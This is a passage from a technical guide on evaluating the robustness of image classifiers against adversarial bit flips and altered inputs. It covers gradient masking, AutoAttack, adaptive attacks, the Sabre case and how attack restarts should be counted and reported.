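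Rakin, He and Fan co-wrote the papers that introduced BFA, the binary defence and the targeted attack. They were as well placed as anyone to test the defence properly, but the first published test missed a far more efficient attack.

Eight months after *T-BFA* appeared, *RA-BNN* (2021), another defence paper, still described binary weights as the most effective protection against BFA so far. That may be correct for the untargeted attack, but a buyer who wants a secure network needs to know about the strongest attack.

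The number of flips an attack uses to break a network is an upper limit on the minimum needed. The figure of 2,253 flips for RandBET in the earlier comparison also comes from untargeted BFA. With the gradient attack, Stutz and colleagues raised the same network's error to 80.36% with 640 flips, so RandBET's apparent lead over the binary network depends partly on which attack was used on each.

### Other defences look different under different attacks

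He, Rakin and colleagues proposed a second defence, piece-wise clustering, which adds a training penalty that gathers the weights into a positive and a negative group. *ZeBRA* (2021) explains that BFA tends to flip the highest bits of small weights, for example changing a stored 0 to −128. Clustering the weights avoids such large shifts. *ZeBRA* introduced another attack and reported that it broke a clustered ResNet-20 on CIFAR10 with fewer flips than BFA did.

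*Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) compared several attacks against the same defence, clustering. On CIFAR10, one older attack succeeded only 52.3% of the time, while the paper's own attack succeeded every time, with about 19 flips on average. That was about 13 more flips than it needed without the defence, so clustering roughly tripled the number required. Testing with only the older attack would have made clustering look more protective than it was.

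These attacks are designed to cause particular wrong answers, so their flip counts can't be compared with the number needed to destroy a network's overall accuracy. But they show that an evaluator should test a defence with attacks other than the one it was designed to stop.

Researchers can also give up on a useful defence because their search is poor. He, Rakin and colleagues concluded that training on adversarial bit flips was not promising. BFA is too slow to run at every training step, but the gradient attack is fast enough, and training with it produces the AdvBET network, which has less than half of Clipping's error at 320 flips. But the method is hard to tune. Training against 320 flips instead of 160 gave a worse network, with an error of 42.79% when tested at 320 flips.

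Because GPUThor succeeded against error correction, a robustness claim that relies on this hardware defence should specify which hammering patterns the evaluator tried.

### Checking the search

#### Loss curves

An evaluator should plot the loss and the robust error on the attack examples after each iteration. If the loss is still rising at the end, the attack needs more iterations. If the loss hardly changes, the step size may be too small or the starting point may be poor. Large swings in the loss suggest the step size is too big.

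The error alone can be misleading. In a BFA run of 192 iterations, Stutz and colleagues saw the loss rise continuously while the error rose in steps of about 10 points. The steps occurred as the network began to give the same wrong label to one class after another. Someone who stopped the attack when the error levelled off might have stopped just before the next class failed.

A high loss doesn't guarantee a high error either, because the loss has no upper limit and a few very confident mistakes can dominate it. The gradient attack keeps the iteration with the highest loss on its 100 images. An evaluator could also save the iteration with the highest error on those images and score both on the evaluation examples.

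#### Step size

Stutz and colleagues found that the gradient attack often gets stuck if the step size is wrong, especially when the attack is untargeted. A step size of 1 worked reasonably well across their networks with enough restarts. Evaluators should tune the step size separately for each network, trying values such as 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, and extend the range if the smallest or largest value works best. Reusing a step size tuned on another network could make a network look more robust than it is.

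#### Normalization layers

A search can miss damaging flips if it leaves out some of the stored parameters. BFA doesn't flip bits in the scale and shift parameters of batch normalization layers, although these are also in memory. Each scale parameter multiplies a whole channel of intermediate results, so flipping one of its bits can alter the entire channel. An evaluator should include these parameters in the search or explain why an attacker couldn't reach them.

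Even without touching them, BFA breaks networks with batch normalization much more easily. Stutz and colleagues measured the average number of flips that it needed to raise the error to at least 90%:

| Network | Batch normalization | Group normalization |
|---|---|---|
| RQuant | 54 | 385 |
| Clipping | 213 | 1,725 |

They believe this is the main reason their networks needed so many more flips than those of Rakin and colleagues. An evaluator comparing two defences should therefore use the same kind of normalization in both networks. Otherwise, the evaluator could mistake the effect of a different layer type for the effect of the defence.

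#### Random flips

Any attack should do much more damage than the same number of random flips. This test is easy to pass, so it is useful mainly for catching programming mistakes, such as an attack that moves the weights in the wrong direction. For example, about 4,400 random flips, a bit error rate of 0.01%, raised RQuant's error only from 4.32% to 4.60%. The untargeted attack on all layers clearly passed the test, reaching 8.54% error with 320 flips, although it missed almost all of the possible damage.

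A more demanding test makes random flips in the places that the attack targets most often. For Clipping, an evaluator could flip the highest bit in 320 randomly chosen weights of the first layer and repeat this many times. If the resulting errors came close to 60.76%, the attack would have succeeded mostly because that layer is fragile, and a better choice of weights within it might do even more damage.

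## Testing against altered inputs

Researchers who study altered images have a standard first test, AutoAttack, which runs a fixed set of four attacks without any tuning. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed it after finding that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could overestimate robustness. It covers only part of an evaluation, which has five steps:

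1. Fix the threat model, the attack budget and the test images, and measure the clean error.
2. Run AutoAttack on every image.
3. Check for signs that the gradients misled the attacks.
4. Study how the defence works and design attacks specifically against it.
5. Count an image as an error if the network mislabelled it from the start or if any attack succeeded on it.

The last step combines the attacks' results for each image because an attacker who alters inputs, unlike one who flips bits, can use whichever attack works on that image.

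Papers on altered inputs usually report robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the robust error.

### Gradient masking in one pixel

Suppose an attacker may change one pixel, whose value is 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. His budget is 0.05, so he can choose any value from 0.47 to 0.57. The network mislabels the image if the value is 0.56 or higher. A gradient attack succeeds easily because the loss rises with the pixel's value, so the attack raises the pixel to 0.57.

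Suppose the defender rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before the image reaches the network. Both 0.52 and 0.521 become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect on the loss. The gradient is therefore zero, and the gradient attack leaves the image unchanged. But the network is no safer, because an attacker can still change the pixel to 0.57, which rounds to 0.6, and the network will mislabel the image.

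An attacker can get around the rounding by guessing. Every value from 0.55 to 0.57 works, which is a fifth of the range, so ten random guesses have an 89% chance of success. Guessing works far less well on a real image with thousands of pixel values. The attacker can also compute the slope as if there were no rounding, then test the altered image with the rounding in place. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Here it recovers the positive slope, which leads the attacker to 0.57.

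Besides rounding, a defence can mask gradients by randomly changing the image or the network, which makes each computed gradient unreliable, or by using very long chains of computation, which can make gradients vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six completely and the seventh partially.

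### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of the projected gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, so evaluators don't have to tune it for each network. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after 22, 41 and 57 steps and more often after that. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. It then continues from the best point so far. Using the same loss, APGD beat the best of six versions of the ordinary attack on 32 of the 43 networks Croce and Hein tested.

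A better step size does not help if the loss is flat. Suppose a network gives an image of a truck the scores 6 for "truck", 4 for "ship" and 1 for "frog". Its probability for "truck" is then about 88%, and the slope of the usual loss, cross-entropy, with respect to the "truck" score is −0.12. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but the probability of "truck" then rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the slope becomes zero.

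AutoAttack therefore runs APGD with a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

DLR = −(score of correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

The DLR loss is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4 for the original scores and −(600 − 400)/(600 − 100) = −0.4 for the enlarged scores. On one published CIFAR10 defence with a clean error of 18.70%, APGD reached a robust error of 20.33% with cross-entropy and 58.84% with the DLR loss.

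The DLR attack is targeted and runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels. As with bit flips, choosing a target often helps. On another CIFAR10 network, targeting raised the robust error from 51.59% to 64.07%.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between two labels. It uses the gradients of the scores, not the loss, so it can succeed where the loss is flat. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can detect the masking that rounding causes. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

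Croce and Hein's results show why the set needs all four attacks. The table gives robust errors for four CIFAR10 networks when each pixel can change by at most about 8/255, or 3% of the brightness range. The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
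|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 55.25% | 55.72% | 55.25% | 46.90% | 55.96% | 52.96% |
| Defence by Pang et al. | 10.52% | 100% | 100% | 64.18% | 100% | 68.6% |
| Defence by Chan et al. | 97.94% | 99.47% | 41.87% | 28.57% | 99.74% | 84.5% |
| k-WTA | 60.01% | 67.66% | 20.72% | 79.56% | 81.50% | 47.6% |

FAB did not raise k-WTA's error above its clean error of 20.72%. Square was the most effective attack on k-WTA but the least effective on two of the other networks.

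Across 49 networks without randomness, AutoAttack produced a higher robust error than the original paper reported in every case but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. In the exception, AutoAttack fell only 0.03 points short of the original evaluation, which had used 180 restarts.

Testing with only one gradient attack can underestimate a network's robust error. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR10 network had a robust error of 48.69% under a 50-step gradient attack and 57.57% under AutoAttack. Another network in the paper, trained only on images altered in a single gradient step, had a clean error of 15.11% and a robust error of 100%.

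### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of networks trained to resist altered images. For each network, it reports the clean accuracy, the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best known robust accuracy (the lowest that any attack has produced). It also marks networks for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. The two robust accuracies are usually the same, but a copy of the table on Nicholas Carlini's website, *Initial Query*, lists a network whose robust accuracy is 58.63% under AutoAttack and 58.50% after an additional attack.

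RobustBench restricts entries to keep out defences that make gradient attacks fail without making the network more robust. It also invites attacks designed for individual defences, which it describes as complementary to AutoAttack.

The RobustBench leaderboard remains the main reference for image classifiers in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack its standard tool, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind. RobustBench covers only robust networks, so its readers can't see how much a defence lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* adds ordinary networks for comparison and finds that the newest robust networks are closer to them in clean accuracy than early ones were. The gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

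Leaderboard rankings can change quickly. Among the CIFAR10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255 in 2020, the most robust had a robust error of 40.47%. That network ranks 32nd in the copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website, and that copy is several years old. Anyone who cites a ranking should give its date, as *Auto-ART* (2026) does for the top ten of March 2026.

### Signs of gradient masking

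Some results are impossible for an attack that works properly, so they reveal a faulty search even when nobody knows how to fix it. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues recommend looking for these:

- **One step beats many.** Many small steps can get stuck on a minor bump in the loss that one large step jumps over. An attacker with more steps could always have taken the single large one, so he should never do worse.
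- **A gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack.** Anyone who has the gradients can ignore them. Square's lead over both versions of APGD on k-WTA is an example.
- **Success stays below 100% at a very large budget.** In the one-pixel example, the gradient attack remains stuck at 0.52 even if the budget grows to 0.5.
- **Random noise finds errors that the gradient attack missed.** Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images.

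Evaluators should make these comparisons for individual images as well as for averages. A gradient attack may have a higher overall success rate than a gradient-free attack but still fail on some images where the gradient-free attack succeeds. Examining those images is a good way to find out why the gradient attack failed.

Athalye and colleagues found such a sign in the published results for thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. A network that combined the encoding with adversarial training had a robust error of 20% under the designers' gradient attack, but 33% on images altered to fool a different network, even though that attack did not use the defended network's gradients. Athalye and colleagues raised the error to 70% with BPDA. Adversarial training alone has an error of about 50% at the same budget, so adding the encoding made the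 network less robust.

Software can check for gradient masking automatically, but there is limited evidence that this works. *Auto-ART* reports that its detector caught 11 of 12 known cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 64% to 100%, and a new defence may mask gradients in a way that none of the 12 did.

### The Sabre case

Sabre filters noise out of an input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its designers published it at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. They claimed that it reduced the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR10 from 29% to 11% at a per-pixel budget of 8/255. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, showed that the published results already contained clear signs of gradient masking:

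| Recommended check | Result in the Sabre paper |
|---|---|
| At a per-pixel budget of 0.5, accuracy should be no better than guessing | About 92.66% |
| An attack should not raise accuracy | On spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% to 95.68% |
| Many steps should beat one | Accuracy was higher after 100 steps than after one |
| Known defences should give their known results | Adversarial training on MNIST had an accuracy of 30% instead of over 90% |
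| The evaluation should include an attack designed for the defence | None |

The cause was one line in the evaluation code that wrapped the noise filter in BPDA, so the attack computed its gradients as if the filter left the input unchanged. BPDA is useful when the true gradient is missing or useless, as with rounding. Sabre's filter already had a usable gradient, and the wrapper replaced it with a much worse one.

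Carlini removed the wrapper and reran the designers' own evaluation. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, robust accuracy fell below 5%, and reached 0% when he increased the steps from 7 to 100. On CIFAR10, with a budget of 8/255, it also fell to 0%.

The designers then released three more versions of the code, and Carlini broke each with a similarly small change:

| Version | Why the gradient attack failed | Carlini's change | Result on CIFAR10 |
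|---|---|---|---|
| Second | A new rounding function had a slope that pointed the wrong way | Applied BPDA to the rounding | 0% accuracy |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels made the slope zero | Left out the rounding during the search | 0% accuracy |
| Fourth | The gradient pointed away from the errors, for unknown reasons | Reversed the direction of the steps | 4% accuracy |

For the second version, Carlini had to train the CIFAR10 network himself because the designers had not released theirs. That version also held up better on MNIST, where his attack succeeded on only 21% of images. But the new code turned every MNIST pixel black or white, and an earlier paper had reported a 13% attack success rate against that simple step alone.

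The designers replied that they took "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and that their threat model excluded gradient-free attacks. Carlini answered that any attacker with access to the gradients can ignore them and use only the loss. He also pointed out that the paper never stated this unusual definition.

Sabre's designers tested it with AutoAttack, among other attacks, and took the fact that AutoAttack did no better than the ordinary gradient attack as evidence of robustness. The full version of AutoAttack includes Square, which uses no gradients. The designers considered such attacks out of scope, so they may have run only part of AutoAttack.

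### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences. The designers of almost all of these defences had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of all 13 substantially below the published claims.

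The result shows that designers often miss effective attacks on their own defences. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The 13 defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every published defence would fail.

A standard set of attacks can miss much of a network's vulnerability, as happened with the k-WTA defence. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive in a layer, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Tramèr and colleagues therefore averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points around the current image before each step. After 100 steps, the network's robust error was 99.84%, compared with a claimed 50.0%. AutoAttack had reached 81.50% on a network with the same defence and almost the same perturbation budget. The adaptive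 attack needed two million gradient computations per image, far more than AutoAttack uses.

Other defences require an attack with a different goal. One detector adds noise to each image and rejects it if the network's scores change unusually. It easily catches standard attacks, because they produce images with either abnormally high confidence or scores very close to a boundary between labels. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The network mislabelled every image, and the detector caught only 17% of them, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged over the noise while altering the images, the detector caught none.

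An evaluator can follow the method that Tramèr and colleagues used:

1. Read the defence's code as well as the paper, and work out which parts could be stopping existing attacks.
2. Start with a simple gradient attack on the complete defence, including any filters or detectors.
3. Choose a loss for which a higher value always means a more successful attack.
4. If the attack fails, find out why, change one thing and try again.

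If the defence rejects overconfident predictions, the third step excludes a loss that only rewards confidence in a wrong label, because even a perfect search using that loss would produce images that the detector catches. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences.

### What each kind of test can support

A fixed set of attacks is still useful because its results are comparable. Adaptive attacks depend on the skill and patience of whoever designs them, so a lower robust error may mean the evaluator tried less hard. AutoAttack applies the same test to every network, and anyone can repeat it with little compute. Scionis and colleagues counted at most 7,566 queries per image at the usual budget. Croce and Hein themselves recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, not as a replacement for adaptive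 attacks.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) makes a stronger case for it, arguing that masked gradients are unlikely to inflate the results because Square doesn't use gradients. This argument is reasonable for a network that differs from an ordinary one only in its training, but much less convincing for a defence that uses rounding, noise, filters or unusual layers, as k-WTA shows.

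An AutoAttack result can support a claim that a network's robust error on the test images is at least a certain amount, or a comparison between networks trained in similar ways. To claim that a network withstands an attacker who knows how it works, its designers need to show that serious adaptive attacks failed. They should describe every attempt and release the code and the trained network, so that other researchers can judge the effort and build on it.

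### Defences that use randomness

Some defences change the image or the network at random for every prediction. The attacker knows how the defence makes these random draws but not what the next one will be. An altered image that works with one draw may fail with the next, so the attacker has to look for a change that works on average. Athalye and colleagues do this by averaging the gradient over n draws, a technique called expectation over transformation:

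average gradient = (gradient under draw 1 + … + gradient under draw n) / n.

The number of draws needed depends on how noisy the gradients are. Suppose the true slope for a pixel is 0.1, and the slopes from individual draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then gives the right direction 54% of the time. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 67%, and averaging 400 raises it to 98%. Croce and Hein use 20 draws per step when they apply AutoAttack to randomized defences. An evaluator can check whether 20 is enough by doubling the number and seeing whether the robust error rises.

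One defence resizes each image at random and adds a random border. Its designers attacked it using a small fixed set of sizes and borders, and reported that the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally got right. They considered it computationally impossible to search over many more random choices. Athalye and colleagues did so by drawing new sizes and borders at each step of the attack, which reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong all ten times. The designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed set, much as bit flips can overfit to the attack examples.

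Croce and Hein tested nine combinations of randomized network and perturbation budget. In every case they found a higher robust error than the original paper reported, by more than 10 percentage points in seven of them. They left the FAB attack out of the combined test because it stops very close to the boundary between two labels, where a new random draw can easily undo the attack.

Averaging over a defence's randomness is not enough if the attack has the wrong objective. The designers of the noise-based detector averaged over its noise, but their attack maximized confidence in a wrong label, which made the images easy to detect. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the randomness to a single draw if an attack on a randomized defence fails. If the attack still fails, it probably has another fault that more averaging won't fix.

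The threat model should also state how many times the attacker may submit the same image. Tramèr and colleagues studied a randomized classifier that mislabelled unaltered images 5 to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who submits an unaltered image 14 times has a 51% chance of at least one error. If one error is enough to cause harm, the average error over draws understates the risk.

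### Whether AutoAttack's rankings are still reliable

Scionis and colleagues found that AutoAttack rankings can change with the attack budget and the choice of distance measure. AutoAttack also doesn't estimate how far its result is from the worst case. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses the AttackBench benchmark to compare each attack with the best result that any tested attack achieved on the same image. This can reveal a weak attack, but the best known result may still be far from the true worst case.

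Results labeled AutoAttack may also come from different tests. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses only a quarter of the test images. It reports robust accuracies about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. A quarter of the CIFAR10 test set is 2,500 images, so a robust error between 30 and 40% has a margin of error of almost ±2 points. A network tested this way could appear to outrank one with a similar score on the leaderboard without being more robust.

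*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites two other criticisms of AutoAttack: its changes to images are often easy to detect, and its results depend on image resolution. Neither criticism shows that AutoAttack ranks networks wrongly under its own threat model, which requires only that the change stay within the budget.

Under the per-pixel limit, a newer combination of attacks by Scionis and colleagues matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 networks over the whole range of budgets, though AutoAttack usually did better at the single budget it was built for. A lead of several points at that budget is therefore still reasonable evidence that one adversarially trained network is more robust than another, but a lead of half a point is too small to show this.

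## Restarting attacks and reporting the worst case

A gradient attack can give a different result each time it runs. It climbs the loss from its starting point and stops at a nearby peak, which may be much lower than the highest one. Once it is stuck, more iterations don't help, but a new starting point may. Stutz and colleagues therefore start each run of their bit-flip attack from a new random set of flips. They call these restarts key because the attack is very sensitive to its settings.

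An evaluator who restarts an attack has to decide how many times to run it and which of the results to report.

### How many restarts a rare success needs

Suppose one restart finds a damaging perturbation with probability q. If the restarts are independent, the chance that at least one of n restarts finds it is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Chance per restart | 5 restarts | 80 restarts | 1,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
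| 10% | 41% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 10% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 8% | 63% |

If each restart has a 2% chance of finding the perturbation, an evaluator who stops after five restarts will miss it nine times out of ten, and one who stops after 80 will still miss it one time in five. It takes 149 restarts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

An evaluator doesn't know q in advance. If 80 restarts all fail, q could still be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence. In general, the upper bound after n failures is about 3/n. If q were 3.7%, an attacker who ran 1,000 restarts would almost certainly succeed. Those restarts would take about four to six hours with the attack of Stutz and colleagues.

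These figures are only a guide, because real restarts often differ in their settings as well as their starting points. Suppose an evaluator divides 80 restarts equally among ten settings, and the attack can find the damaging flips with only one of them, with a 2% chance per restart. The eight restarts with that setting give a 15% chance of success, compared with 80% if all 80 had used it. A sensible plan is to try a few restarts with every setting and then spend most of the remaining time on the settings that worked best.

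### Eighty restarts against five

For each network and attack budget, Stutz and colleagues ran their own attack 80 times and the older BFA five times, and reported the highest robust error from each. Their 80 restarts included targeted and untargeted attacks, some on all layers and others on only the most vulnerable ones. The BFA runs were all untargeted and searched the whole network.

This comparison is a fair way to measure how robust a network is, because damaging flips within the budget count no matter how many attempts it took to find them. But if the comparison is meant to show that one search method is better than another, both methods should have similar effort and similar choices.

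The two attacks differ less in computing time than in number of restarts. At 320 flips, five BFA restarts take about 5 to 11 minutes, and 80 restarts of the gradient attack take about 20 to 27 minutes. In the time used for the gradient attack, BFA could have had roughly 10 to 25 restarts. Even 80 BFA restarts would have taken less than three hours, so the researchers could easily have run them.

More restarts would probably have helped BFA somewhat, since its results vary with the sample of images it uses.

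The choice of objective and layer matters more here, since the gradient attack did slightly less damage than BFA when it was also untargeted and free to flip bits anywhere. The published results show that searching over several objectives and layers finds attacks that do far more damage than standard BFA. They don't show that projected gradient steps are better than BFA's one-by-one flips. Testing that would require giving BFA the same targets, layers and computing time.

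### When to stop

To choose the number of restarts, an evaluator can plot the highest robust error found so far after each restart and stop when the curve levels off. But a curve drawn in the order of the runs can be misleading, because it may stay flat for 50 restarts and then jump if successes are rare.

A smoother curve comes from averaging over all possible orders. For each n, the evaluator takes the highest error in every possible group of n restarts and averages these values. This requires no new attacks. Suppose most of 80 restarts reach an error of 20% and the rest reach 60%:

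| Number of restarts | Average highest error if 2 of 80 reach 60% | Average highest error if 20 of 80 reach 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.9% | 50.9% |
| 20 | 37.6% | 60.0% |
| 40 | 50.1% | 60.0% |
| 80 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Both searches end at 60%, but only the one with 20 successes has levelled off. In the other, going from 40 to 80 restarts still adds almost ten points, so the evaluator should continue. Evaluators should also report how many restarts came close to the highest error, because if only one restart reached it, worse flips may remain undiscovered.

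Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar check for iterations, doubling their number to see whether the attack succeeds more often. Doubling works for restarts too, but the size of the gain matters more than whether there is one. If all restarts use the same settings, a second batch of equal size has an even chance of beating the first, though perhaps only slightly. A reasonable rule is to stop when doubling the number of restarts raises the error by less than the margin of error from the evaluation examples.

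For attacks that alter inputs, Carlini and colleagues report that earlier work found at least ten random starting points effective. They also warn that running several nearly identical attacks adds little. Ten starting points is a good number to begin with, but some networks need far more.

### Restarts that overturned a defence

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, introduced logit pairing, a defence against altered images. It trains a network to give similar logits (output scores for the possible labels) to two paired images. Adversarial logit pairing pairs an image with its altered version. Clean logit pairing uses two unaltered images, so training takes much less computation. A related method, logit squeezing, penalizes large logits. Kannan and colleagues reported that, on two image collections, clean logit pairing protected networks almost as well as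 adversarial training against attackers without access to the weights.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested these defences against attackers with full access. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks for the two low-compute methods because the original researchers had not released theirs. On MNIST, they allowed each pixel to change by up to 76.5 on a scale from 0 to 255 and attacked 1,000 images. The table shows their accuracies converted to robust errors.

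| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55, 1 restart | 200 steps of 50, 1 restart | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 37.6% | 70.9% | 95.9% |
| Logit squeezing | 29.4% | 61.0% | 95.0% |
| Adversarial training | 4.8% | 7.3% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 3.4% | 6.2% | 14.3% |

With the default settings, the attack took 40 steps of 2.55, which can move a pixel by at most 102. The allowed range is 153 wide, so an attack that starts near one end cannot reach the other. More and larger steps roughly doubled the error on the two defences that need little compute.

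The last two columns differ only in the number of restarts. Going from one restart to 10,000 raised the attack's success rate by 25 points against clean logit pairing and 34 points against logit squeezing, but by fewer than five against ordinary adversarial training. Logit squeezing appeared to protect more than a third of the images after one restart, but it protected only one in twenty after 10,000.

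Restarts also changed the ranking of the two adversarially trained networks. Adding logit pairing seemed to help slightly after one restart and to hurt slightly after 10,000. With only 1,000 images, both gaps could be due to chance, so this experiment does not show that logit pairing helps.

Mosbach and colleagues explain the results by plotting the loss around individual images. The defences that take little compute create many small peaks in the loss where a gradient attack gets stuck, which is a form of gradient masking. Of the 10,000 starting points tried per image, almost all led to an error for some images, but only a few did for others.

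This variation between images is another reason to treat the restart formula only as a guide. If each restart had the same 70.9% chance of succeeding on every image, four restarts would break more than 99% of the images, but 4.1% survived all 10,000 restarts. An attack's average success rate over all images is therefore a poor predictor of how many restarts the hardest ones need.

Switching to another attack did not remove the need for restarts. Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. With one restart, SPSA reached 55.2% on clean logit pairing and 45.9% on logit squeezing, less than the tuned gradient attack, also with one restart.

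Restarts mattered less on CIFAR10. For logit squeezing, better step settings raised the robust error from 73.0% to 93.0%, and 100 restarts raised it further to 98.3%. An evaluator should therefore tune the step size and the number of iterations before running many restarts.

Mosbach and colleagues also tested a TinyImageNet network that the original researchers had trained with adversarial logit pairing and released. Its robust error was 68.2% with the weakest attack, 90.0% with better step settings, and 96.4% with 100 restarts. Because this was the original network, differences in training can't explain its failure.

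### Where the restarts begin

Most attacks on images restart by adding random noise to the pixels. Another method picks a random direction for the output scores, such as "truck" down and "ship" up, and changes the image over a few steps to push the scores that way before starting the attack. The network's outputs vary more across these starting points than across those made with random noise, so the restarts are less likely to get stuck in the same place.

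In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared starting attacks from pixel noise with starting them from random score directions. They tested nearly 50 defended networks, with four restarts and 100 iterations per image in total. For one CIFAR10 defence, whose designers had reported a robust error of 22.32%, the error was 47.23% with pixel noise and 80.27% with random score directions. Longer attacks raised it to about 99%.

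The best directions vary from one defence to another. Liu and colleagues therefore record which directions led to errors in the first restart and favour similar ones in later restarts. To test whether the choice of direction matters, they also ran a version that favoured the opposite directions. With five restarts of 30 iterations on the same defence, the robust error was 75.18% when favouring opposite directions, 90.01% with random directions and 92.25% when favouring similar ones.

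On most of the adversarially trained networks in the comparison, changing how starting points were chosen changed the error by only a few tenths of a percentage point. A large difference between starting methods therefore suggests that the error is still rising with more search and that the defence may be masking its gradients.

Liu and colleagues also save time by dropping images that are hard to attack. Before each restart, they sort the images by loss and drop those with the lowest loss. They drop none at first, then increase the share by about ten percentage points per restart. Their complete attack produced a higher robust error than AutoAttack on every network, by about 0.1 points on average, with about a tenth as many forward passes.

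Dropping images can make a network look stronger than it is, but never weaker, because the evaluator counts every dropped image as correctly classified. The risk is greater if a defence distorts the loss so that an image with a low loss may still be easy to attack. The shortcut also doesn't carry over directly to bit flips. All images share the same damaged network, so a search that ignored the difficult ones would optimize for the wrong average.

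### Two different worst cases

Once the restarts are finished, evaluators can combine them in different ways. Suppose three restarts attack the same five examples:

| Example | Restart A | Restart B | Restart C | Any restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
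| 5 | right | right | right | right |
| Robust error | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

The mean over the three restarts is 33%, the worst single restart gives 40%, and 80% of the examples fail under at least one restart. In symbols, let e(r, x) be 1 if restart r makes the network wrong on example x, and 0 otherwise. Then

worst single restart: max over r of [ average over x of e(r, x) ]

per-example worst case: average over x of [ max over r of e(r, x) ].

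The per-example figure is always at least as high as the figure for the worst single restart, which is always at least as high as the mean.

For bit flips, the right figure is the error from the worst single restart, 40%, because the attacker has to choose one damaged network for all inputs. Counting every example that any restart broke would assume the attacker could use a different network for each input. With many restarts, this greatly overstates the error. If 80 sets of flips each broke a different random 20% of the images, almost every image would fail under at least one set, but an attacker who had to choose one set could cause an error of only about 20%. The per-example figure is right only if the threat model lets the attacker replace the flips before each input.

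For altered inputs, the right figure is usually the per-example worst case, 80%, because the attacker can use whichever restart works on each image. If the attacker must make the same change to every image, the right figure is the result of the worst single restart.

The mean is appropriate for random bit errors, where nobody chooses the error pattern. It doesn't describe either attacker, because neither would pick a restart at random.

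Carlini and colleagues give another reason to use the per-example worst case for inputs. Researchers sometimes report that network A is more robust against one attack and network B against another, but this doesn't show which is more robust overall. Combining all attacks on each image gives one figure per network. Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack often comes very close to this figure. In the AutoAttack results from the previous section, the gap between the two was 0.24 points for standard adversarial training and almost two points for the k-winners-take-all defence.

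### Why the highest of many results is slightly too high

Picking the highest of many measurements favours those that chance pushed up. Suppose 80 restarts find 80 different sets of flips, and each set has a true error of exactly 26%. On 9,000 images, the measured errors vary around 26% with a standard deviation of 0.46 points. If they vary independently, the highest will be about 1.1 points too high on average.

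The bias grows with the number of restarts, but it depends much more on the number of images:

| Evaluation examples | Bias with 5 restarts | Bias with 80 restarts | Bias with 1,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
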